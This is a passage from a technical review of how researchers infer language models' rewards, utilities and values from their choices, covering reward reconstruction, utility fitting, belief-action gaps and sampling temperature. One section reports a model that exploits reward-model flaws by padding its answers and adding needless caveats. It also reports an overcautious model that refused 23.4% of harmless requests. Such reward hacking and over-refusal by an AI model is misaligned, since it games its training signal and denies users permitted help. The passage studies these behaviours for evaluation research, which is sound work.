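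The method assumes that the trained model scores higher on its own reward than the alternatives do. Suppose the only features are rudeness and length, each scored from 0 to 1. The trained model averages 0.1 for rudeness and 0.3 for length, and the original model averages 0.5 and 0.6. The differences are −0.4 and −0.3, so the weight vector of norm 1 that gives the trained model the largest advantage is −0.8 for rudeness and −0.6 for length. If training penalised only rudeness and the answers became shorter as a side effect, the inferred reward would still penalise length.

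Joselowitz and colleagues used pairs of texts, a non-toxic one to represent the trained model and a toxic one to represent the original. They adjusted the reward to score the non-toxic text higher, and penalised wrong orderings more heavily than they rewarded correct ones. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the reward inferred from the smaller model classified 84% correctly, and the reward inferred from the larger model classified 89% correctly.

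They also retrained the original models with the inferred rewards. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the inferred reward and to 6.7% with the original reward. The larger model's rate fell from 23.7% to 22.3% with the inferred reward and to 22.2% with the original. The larger model's result is a weak test because even the original reward barely changed its behaviour.

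The accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, and the inferred rewards scored slightly higher than the reward model used in training. A perfect copy of that reward model would have made the same mistakes, so the method found a good measure of toxicity but not exactly the reward. The researchers also made the task easier by choosing toxic and non-toxic examples for the method to separate. An evaluator studying an unfamiliar model would not know which contrast to look for.

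The method also produced a different reward function in each of its 60 rounds of training. Joselowitz and colleagues show eight that classified text about equally well but spread their rewards differently. Some mostly penalised toxic text, while others mostly rewarded clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. It is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the model is aiming at, because two reward functions can rank every pair of sentences identically but differ on how answering compares with saying nothing. Suppose saying nothing is worth 0. Silence is then as good as a clean answer if toxic text is worth −10 and clean text 0, but only as good as a toxic answer if toxic text is worth 0 and clean text 10.

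### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A more recent method, from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compares a model after RLHF with the same model before it. It assumes that the two are related by

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(\beta R(x, y))}{Z(x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y is a response, R is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann rule applied on top of the earlier model's habits. If every response had the same reward, the model would behave just as it did before. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt:

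$$\beta\,[R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2)] = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Suppose a model now gives a polite reply 90% of the time and a rude one 10% of the time. The inferred reward depends on what it did before:

| Polite replies before training | Polite replies after | Inferred advantage of politeness (β = 1) |
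|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |

The method therefore recovers only what RLHF added, not everything the model favours. If the earlier model already had an unwanted aim and RLHF did not change it, the inferred reward would not reflect it.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for long responses, because it is a sum over every possible text. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a reward network to find the odd one out:

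1. Take a prompt, and draw one response from the later model and four from the earlier one.
2. Have the network score all five.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula.
4. Adjust the network to make the later model's response more probable, and repeat with other prompts.

If the right response scores 2 and the other four score 0, the network gives it a probability of e² / (e² + 4), or about 65%. Beigi and colleagues prove that Z(x) and the earlier model's probabilities cancel out of this calculation, leaving the reward up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. The scores can therefore rank responses to one prompt, but they can't show whether the model's objective ranks one situation above another.

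To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on five existing reward models in turn, and compared each with its reconstruction. They had several measures of success:

| Measure | Range over the five reward models |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the true and inferred rewards | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Pairs of responses that both rewards order the same way | 84% to 88% |
| Overlap between the responses that each places in its top 10% | 89% to 93% |
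| Win rate of a model retrained on the inferred reward against the original | 46% to 49% |

(The introduction to *IR³* gives the correlation as at least 0.89 throughout, which the paper's results do not support.) For the last and most demanding measure, Beigi and colleagues trained the earlier model on the inferred reward and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the model trained on the true reward. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 preferred the two models' responses equally often.

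They then asked whether simpler methods would work just as well. Imitation learning trains the earlier model to copy the later one's responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the later model's responses over its own, without a separate reward network.

| Model | Average true reward | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation learning | 3.78 | 38.5% |
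| Trained on the inferred reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| RLHF model itself | 4.55 | 50% |

The inferred reward did much better than plain copying, which suggests that it captured something about why the later model's responses were better. But DPO came even closer to the later model without producing a separate statement of the objective. So reproducing a model's behaviour is not enough to show that someone has found its objective in a form they can inspect.

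The test also favoured the method because the decision rule it assumes was close to correct by design. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and the ideal result is exactly the formula that the method assumes. The formula might not fit so well for a model that has been through several kinds of training, with different rewards at each stage. An outside evaluator would also need responses from the model as it was before RLHF, which developers often don't release.

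### Does predicting preferences show that the objective was found?

Both studies report that the inferred reward usually scores the better of two texts higher. This doesn't establish that the model's objective has been recovered, because two quite different objectives can agree on most ordinary comparisons. Suppose the longer of two answers is also the better one 90% of the time. A reward that only counted words would then agree with a reward for quality on 90% of pairs, a higher rate than was achieved by any of the five reconstructions. The two rewards would differ only in the rare pairs where the shorter answer is better, or when a model is trained to maximise one of them. A model trained to maximise word count would pad its answers.

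This is why the retraining test matters. GPT-4 would have detected the padding, so a word-counting reward would probably have failed. But the test is limited because Beigi and colleagues reused the original training settings, including the penalty that keeps a model close to its predecessor. An inferred reward could pass under those settings and still fail if a more capable model were optimized for it more strongly.

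Beigi and colleagues also tried to interpret the inferred reward. They broke it into many features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal state using only a few features at a time. They then looked for features that made unusually large contributions to the scores of responses known to exploit flaws in the reward model. In a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features in four groups: needless elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

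Retraining an overcautious model with a penalty on the suspect features reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused harmful ones about as often as before. This is better evidence than predictive accuracy that the features matter, because changing their weight in the reward changed the behaviour in the expected direction. But the procedure needs between 100 and 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so somebody must already suspect what the model is doing wrong.

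### Utilities fitted to choices between outcomes

When a finished model's reward is unknown, researchers can ask the model to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. Each model had to name the outcome it preferred by replying only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

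They fitted the choices with a Thurstonian model, a kind of random utility model. It assumes that an outcome has no single fixed value. Whenever the outcome comes up, its value is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the language model chooses the option with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

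where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is 1 for x and 0 for y, and both variances are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. If both standard deviations rise from 1 to 2, the figure falls to 64%.

When every outcome has the same variance, the Thurstonian model gives almost the same probabilities as the Boltzmann rule. However, the Thurstonian model can make some outcomes noisier than others, while the Boltzmann rule has one choice precision for all of them. In both, the noise doesn't systematically favor any option, and there is no term for a habit such as picking whichever option comes first.

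Mazeika and colleagues then asked whether the choices were coherent, meaning that a single ranking could explain them. A cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, is a clear sign of incoherence. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

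Other tests showed similar trends. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

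The exchange rates between lives drew the most attention. For each group of people, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives, then used the curves to find how many lives in one group the model would value the same as a given number in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Such a ratio is sensitive to how the utilities respond to numbers. If two groups share the slope a, the ratio between them is

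$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = \exp\!\left(\frac{b_2 - b_1}{a}\right)$$

If the intercepts differ by 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 when a is 1, but 12 when a is 0.2. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate from a mild preference between groups. The ratio would describe its choices correctly but exaggerate how strongly it favours one group.

Coherence also doesn't show whose preferences the choices express. Mazeika and colleagues used the same procedure on a Llama model that they had told to answer as various American politicians. The fitted utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. Rankings that were mostly noise could not have matched at 0.98. So a language model can express coherent preferences for a character it is playing, and those it expresses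 without such an instruction may belong to the assistant character that its developers trained it to play. The assistant character's preferences would still matter if they guided the model's actions, but low rates of cycling don't show that they do.

### Option order, wording and forced choice

Language models' answers, like people's answers to surveys, depend on how questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues tested this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by changing the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and by placing the questions inside long passages of software engineering text. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, which is good evidence that the average ranking does not depend on trivial details of the prompt, at least for these two models.

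The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when its preferences were weak. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to pick one option. They average over the two orders, so "always A" counts as a 50–50 choice, and find that the utilities then predict other choices considerably better.

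A simple bias towards one letter would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model adds 1 to the value of whatever stands first and then picks the higher total. If the money is worth 0.5 more than the car, the model answers "A" in both orders:

| Order | Value of option A | Value of option B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money first | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0 | A |
| Car first | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 | A |

A model may value a sum of money more than the alternative but still answer "A" in both orders because of position bias. Averaging over the two orders would then record indifference, and it would also improve the fit, because it cancels the bias. The better fit therefore shows that position and value both affect the answer and that averaging removes most of the effect of position, but it doesn't establish that "always A" means "no preference". Unlike the indifference account, the bias account predicts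 hidden preferences among options of similar value, which a finer test could look for by, for example, offering $2,900 and $3,100.

Researchers in neighbouring fields are more doubtful about such measurements. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined studies that give language models social science surveys to find out which culture's values they share. These studies assume that the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design, and that a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts its agreement on others. Khan and colleagues tested both assumptions, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They report significant limitations in the survey approach.

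Another problem arises when researchers use the size of a utility and not just the ranking. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to estimate what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should accept about $10 to swap the first for the second. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers.

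Their models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the finding doesn't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*. But it shows why a low rate of cycles isn't enough to support an exchange rate. A model can rank three items consistently and still give differences between them that don't add up, and exchange rates depend on those differences. One response is to estimate the errors together with the preferences, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

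### Do preferred outcomes motivate the model?

If the fitted utilities describe an objective, a model should do more to bring about outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this prediction on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices among religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the earlier finding of coherence held up in newer models.

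Next, each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked in its top third and once for an outcome it had ranked in its bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing the promises.

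The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Zhou and Ackerman ran further comparisons to find out whether anything in the prompt could change the quality:

| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
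| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort worked in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Length may explain part of that effect, since the appeal made incident reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But the appeal also improved specific qualities, such as the fluency of translations.

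The models' work was worse when winning a competition would fund a harmful cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. This rules out the explanation that the models ignored the promises because they didn't believe winning would really fund anything. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The models therefore responded to a consequence when it resembled something from their safety training, but not when it only ranked low on their own fitted scale.

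This is strong evidence that one kind of behaviour doesn't follow from the fitted utilities, though other kinds still might. Writing quality is a demanding test because training rewards good writing whatever is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Together, the results suggest that the utilities help predict what a model picks or recommends in other situations. They don't yet support the larger claim that a model will work towards what it ranks highly, which would make a bad ranking dangerous.

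### Estimating beliefs and values separately

A model's choices depend on both what it believes and what it values. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the two separately for GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid like the ones in the study by Arghal and colleagues. The method uses the model's internal activity, so it can't be applied to outputs alone.

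To infer the model's beliefs, they trained probes to predict the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They combined the predictions into a probability for each of the game's 142 possible states. To infer its values, they used a one-step form of inverse reinforcement learning. This method gives each state a value g, a weighted sum of features taken from the model's activations. It assumes that the model chooses among its four moves by the Boltzmann rule, where a move is worth as much as the state it leads to. They then searched for the weights that make the model's actual moves most probable.

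With both estimates, they could split the loss from a bad decision into two parts. Suppose the agent is 60% sure it is in a place where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and otherwise the values are reversed. Given these beliefs, going left has an expected value of 0.6 and going right 0.4. If the agent goes right, it loses 0.2 in expectation, which is the belief–action gap. It loses another 0.4 from not knowing its position, because with certainty it could always earn 1. The total expected loss is 0.6.

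Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities at 3,194 steps, once when the model had to move immediately and once after it had reasoned in writing:

| Average per step | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, although the beliefs were harder to decode. The probe located the agent to within one square of its true position in 96% of unseen states before reasoning but only 61% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the better fit did not come from a more accurate representation of the grid.

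How much weight this deserves depends on how accurate the inferred values are. On states not used for fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for picking one of four moves at random. Before reasoning, the model also favoured some moves heavily, so always predicting the most common move may work at least as well. Even after reasoning, more than half of the moves went against the prediction. Such a move could mean that the model failed to act on its values or that the inferred values are wrong, and the gap doesn't distinguish between the two.

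Weak features probably did not cause the errors. In a control experiment on a different grid with four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves. When Okcu and colleagues replaced those moves with a perfect planner's and refitted the values, accuracy rose to 96.0%, so the features could capture a consistent objective if the moves followed one. The model's own moves did not follow a simple ranking of neighbouring states, partly because the software sampled them with some randomness.

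Okcu and colleagues set β to 1 and repeated the analysis with several other settings. Each time, the belief–action gap fell after reasoning and the uncertainty of the decoded beliefs rose. This shows that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, but it doesn't test whether the Boltzmann rule describes how the model chooses. Only the product of β and the values matters, so the weights in g can adjust to offset a new β, apart from the effects of a penalty on large weights and the limited length of training. The uncertainty of the beliefs comes from the probes and doesn't involve β.

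More direct evidence suggests that the model can have the right information and not use it. In three cases it moved into a wall, although it correctly said that the direction was blocked when asked. This is a small number of cases, and a separate question may bring out information that the model did not use when it moved. But the same pattern appears on a larger scale in the model's reasoning. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points and asked for a move each time. In 682 cases the preferred move had changed since the last stop, but the accuracy of the model's answers about its current situation had changed in only 14 of them.

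The text of the reasoning did change the preferred move. When the researchers inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that move every time if its original preference was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even if the preference was 95% or higher. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases. The grid and the goal stayed the same, so an evaluator who inferred the model's values from the final move alone would have reached different conclusions because of one added sentence.

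## Does the sampling temperature control how closely choices follow values?

Nobody can directly observe how closely a model's choices follow its values (its choice precision, β), but evaluators can often set its sampling temperature, T. If T controlled β, they could look up β in the settings instead of estimating it.

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The software then turns the logits u into probabilities:

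$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j / T)}$$

Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between any two token probabilities at T = 1 to the power 1/T. If one token is 1.5 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 2.25 times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 1.2 times as likely at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1. This is the Boltzmann rule, with logits as the values and 1/T as the choice precision.

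### Answers of a single token

This match can be used when the whole answer is one token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used it to measure attitudes to financial risk. Their prompt describes two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, then asks the model to name the one it prefers by replying only "A" or "B". They treat each letter's logit as the utility of the corresponding portfolio.

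Drawing a token with the formula above is equivalent to choosing with a random utility model like the Thurstonian one, except that the random part of each value follows a Gumbel distribution and grows with T. Economists who fit such models to people have to estimate the fixed part of each value from those people's choices, but researchers can read it directly from an open-weight language model.

The equivalence holds for any next token, including the one after "The capital of France is", so it doesn't show that logits express preferences. For that, Buchanan and Foster need further assumptions. The main one is that a logit is a rescaled utility,

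$$u_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

where ζ is the same for every token in a prompt and κ is the same in every prompt. Choice precision is then κ/T. They also assume that the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation s is

$$V = \mu - r(\mu^2 + s^2)$$

where r measures aversion to risk. Measuring utility in percentage points of return fixes its scale, without which κ would have no meaning. Finally, they assume that the position of an option adds a constant to its logit, which they remove by showing each pair in both orders.

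They tested twelve models in June 2026, without letting any of them reason first. All twelve were averse to risk, with r between 0.003 and 0.011. The estimates of κ varied much more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B. To see what this means for temperature, take one portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The fitted values imply these chances of choosing the second, leaving out any effect of position:

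| Model | κ | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 96% | 82% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Halving the temperature doubles the choice precision within each row, but precision at the same temperature differs greatly between rows. The temperature therefore gives little information about a model without an estimate of κ.

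Buchanan and Foster then found that the logits behave like utilities in some ways. Once they corrected for position, every model ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above the alternative, and the models' rankings rarely contained cycles. But when both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position. On an index where 1 means equal probabilities and 0 means the model always picks the same position, GPT-4o scored 0.009, and the best score was 0.836.

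Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed the odds between the original two. Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the values of those options, so the odds should stay the same if the values do. GPT-4o scored 0.301 on the index for this test, which corresponds to a nearly sixfold change in the odds.

Buchanan and Foster point out that choosing by position between identical portfolios does no harm, but they also find that the instability can affect choices between portfolios of nearly equal value. Temperature divides the whole logit, including any part that comes from position, so lowering it can make a model's choices follow its values less closely, even when the answer is a single token. Suppose the second option is better by 0.5 logits, but the first gets a bonus of 1 logit for its position. The model then picks the worse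 option 62% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.25.

To test the method, they trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a known risk aversion and estimated it on new portfolios. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates are close but miss by more than three of the reported standard errors, although the paper places both targets inside the 95% intervals. The training used the same utility formula as the estimation, so the test shows that the method can recover a preference of the assumed form, but not that models without this training have preferences of that form.

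### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning z that could lead to it:

$$P_T(A) = \sum_z P_T(z)\, P_T(A \mid z)$$

Temperature acts on the probability of each token in a line of reasoning, not on an answer's total probability, summed over the lines of reasoning that end in it. Suppose that at T = 1 a model has a 0.4 probability of following a line of reasoning that ends in answer B, and a 0.3 probability of following each of two others that end in answer A. It then answers A 60% of the time.

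If the three lines diverge at a single token and are deterministic after it, their probabilities at T = 0.25 are proportional to the fourth powers of the original ones. Those powers are 0.0256 for the line ending in B and 0.0081 for each line ending in A, so the chance of A is 0.0162 / 0.0418, or about 39%. As T approaches 0, the chance of A also approaches 0, because the model almost always follows the most likely line, which ends in B. The two answers are equally likely at a T of about 0.42.

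No Boltzmann rule with fixed values for A and B can do this. Its odds are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp(\beta (v_A - v_B))$$

and changing β between positive values cannot move these odds from one side of 1 to the other. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves the general version: as β rises, the odds between any two options always shift towards the one with the higher value. An evaluator who took the temperature for 1/β would have to say that the model valued A more highly at T = 1 and B more highly at T = 0.25.

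The effect of temperature also depends on where the lines of reasoning separate. Suppose the two lines that end in A start with the same token, which has a probability of 0.6, and split evenly later on. All three lines have the same probabilities as before at T = 1, but lowering the temperature now favours A:

| Temperature | Chance of A if all three lines part at one token | Chance of A if the two A lines share their first token |
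|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 84% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% |

The last column follows a Boltzmann rule exactly because the answer depends on a single choice between two tokens. Real reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and branch at any of them, so nobody can tell from the temperature alone whether lowering it will strengthen a preference or reverse it. Nobody can tell from the answers at T = 1 either, since both columns are 60% there.

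### Measuring choice precision at several temperatures

The alternative is to estimate choice precision from a model's choices and see how it changes with temperature. Helzner developed a method for this, based on subjective expected utility, the theory that a rational agent weighs the value of each outcome by how likely the agent thinks it is. The method has three parts:

1. Beliefs. Each option has a list of numbers describing it, and a weighted sum of them, put through the softmax formula, gives the probability of each outcome.
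2. Utilities. The worst outcome has a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, with the others in between.
3. Choice. The probability of choosing an option follows the Boltzmann rule, with the option's expected utility as its value.

Suppose there are three outcomes, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. An option that leads to them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.65. If the only alternative is worth 0.5 and the choice precision is 20, the agent picks the better option 95% of the time. But an agent who believes that the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and values the middle outcome at 0.7 assigns the option the same expected utility. Beliefs and utilities affect the choices only through expected utility, so an observer can learn little about either one separately from the choices.

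Helzner confirmed this in simulation, by drawing an agent's characteristics at random, generating its choices and trying to recover the characteristics from them. The estimates of choice precision were good, and their 90% intervals contained the true value in 45 of 50 cases, as expected. The estimates of beliefs and utilities stayed very uncertain. Replacing half of 50 choices with ones that had stated probabilities narrowed the intervals for utilities by only 0.8%, although such choices should help in theory because they reveal utilities without involving the agent's beliefs. Increasing the number of choices from 25 to 50 was more useful for choice precision, reducing its typical error by 27%.

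Good recovery is not guaranteed, because a wider spread of expected utilities can in principle offset a lower precision. Helzner found that this did not happen with the prior and design used in the simulations. The simulated agents also made choices according to the model the method assumes, and real language models may not.

The experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. In one task, they chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between gambles on urns that paid up to $3, some with unclear odds. Each model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble, and other software converted these assessments into the lists of numbers that the method needs. The model then chose among two to four of the assessed options. It made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and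 from 0 to 1 for Claude.

For each combination, Helzner estimated how much choice precision changes when the temperature rises by 1:

| Model and task | Change in precision | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
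| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

GPT-4o's choices became less precise at higher temperatures in both tasks, and this conclusion held under three other priors. The results for Claude don't rule out an effect of temperature. On the insurance claims, the experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more in either direction, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The probability that GPT-4o's decline on that task was steeper than Claude's is about 82%.

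Even for GPT-4o, the estimates don't follow 1/T. The table compares its estimates on the urns with what the 1/T rule would give, starting from the estimate at T = 1:

| Temperature | Estimated precision | Precision under the 1/T rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | unlimited |
| 0.3 | 107 | 280 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 120 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 56 |

The two columns are similar at higher temperatures, but the estimates level off at lower ones, where the rule predicts a steep rise. The method may explain part of this gap, since the prior made values above about 124 unlikely and so pulled high estimates down. Some of the model's departures from expected utility may also have nothing to do with sampling. If it favours a certain position or misjudges a gamble in the same way every time, lowering the temperature won't correct the error.

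The estimates describe the whole procedure, and temperature affected the written assessments as well as the final choices, so Helzner can't say at which stage GPT-4o became less precise. A low estimate could also mean that the model was consistently pursuing something other than expected utility. With the urns, for instance, a dislike of unclear odds could show up as pessimistic beliefs or as low precision. Helzner therefore compares estimates only within one design and does not treat them as scores for rationality.

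### Can models randomise when they need to?

So far, randomness has been a departure from good choice. In some games it is part of good choice, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether models randomise in such a game, called asymmetric matching pennies. Each player picks one of two actions without seeing the other's pick. One version had these prizes:

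| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $800, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other has no reason to prefer either action. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 100 + 700q dollars from Top and 200 − 100q from Bottom, and these are equal when q = 1/8. The same calculation for Column shows that Row should play Top half the time. Row's large prize therefore changes how often Column should play Left, but not how often Row should play Top.

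The Boltzmann rule can't produce this equilibrium. When Row mixes evenly, Column's two actions have the same expected value, so a Boltzmann chooser picks each half the time at any choice precision, rather than picking one of them one time in eight as the equilibrium requires. Similarly, Foster found that when models answered without reasoning, raising the temperature moved their choices towards one half, which matches the equilibrium for Row but not for Column.

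Six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also played with reasoning enabled. As Row, they chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time in games with the large prize, close to the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment. Their choices were nearly deterministic, even though most of these runs used a temperature of 1. When Row's top prize was four or eight times the base prize, the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B chose Top in all 40 replies to each of 65 prompt versions, out of 72.

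When Row's top prize was only twice the base prize, the two actions were equally attractive, and the overall share of Top was close to the correct 50%. This happened only because Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, and Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts. An evaluator looking only at the total would have concluded that the model randomised perfectly or that its choice precision was zero.

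In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster sampled for close reading, the model worked out the equilibrium in its reasoning and then argued for a single action, so ignorance of the theory was not always the problem. One reply compared the equilibrium to flipping a coin and went on, "But since I have to pick one".

A second task removed the game and told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Answering without reasoning, Gemma 4 gave the likelier letter all 23,040 times when the probabilities were unequal, such as one third and two thirds, at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. A large enough gap between the two letters' logits would explain this, because dividing the gap by 1.5 would still leave the other letter with almost no chance. None of the three open-weight models matched the stated probabilities at any temperature.

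Reasoning made the choices less random at the same temperature. At T = 1, Qwen3.8 27B's choices differed from the stated probabilities by an average of 9.1 percentage points without reasoning and 18.4 with it. This is strong evidence against treating temperature as a measure of choice precision, because the spread of answers changed while the temperature stayed the same. Showing models their last few choices brought some overall shares closer to the target, but the models achieved this by filling quotas. When told to choose evenly, Gemma 4 picked each letter exactly five times in all 48 sequences of ten choices.

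In this task, a tool that supplied random numbers cut the six models' average error from between 15 and 19 points to between 1 and 3, about what exact randomisation would give with so few trials. In the game, models could choose whether to use the tool, and some rarely did when Row's prize was large. Gemma 4, for example, used it in 7% of those decisions. An opponent who knew the habits of Gemma 4, Gemini, Qwen or the third open-weight model, Nemotron, could still have earned between 4% and 14% more than in equilibrium.

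### Temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt can produce different answers, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group calculations. These rounding differences can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely, and in a long line of reasoning one changed token can change everything after it.

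Neither experiment measures how often this happens. Foster took one reply to each version of a prompt at temperature zero, which can show the effects of letters and listing order but not variation between identical runs. Helzner gave each problem three times, but with the options in different orders. Averaging answers over orders makes position bias look like noise, so an evaluator has to both repeat the identical prompt and vary it to tell the two apart.

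## Are a model's errors random noise around its best answer?

The Boltzmann rule treats every kind of error as noise, because choice precision, β, is its only explanation for a model not picking the best option. Under the rule, the odds between two options depend only on β and the difference between their values. If β and the values stay fixed and every choice is a fresh draw, five predictions follow:

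- Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. With β = 2, a model prefers an option worth 1 less than the alternative 12% of the time, and an option worth 3 less 0.2% of the time.
- The best option is always the most frequent choice.
- Adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two.
- Features that don't affect an option's value, such as its place in the list, make no difference.
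- Repeated attempts vary independently, so one attempt at a question doesn't influence the next.

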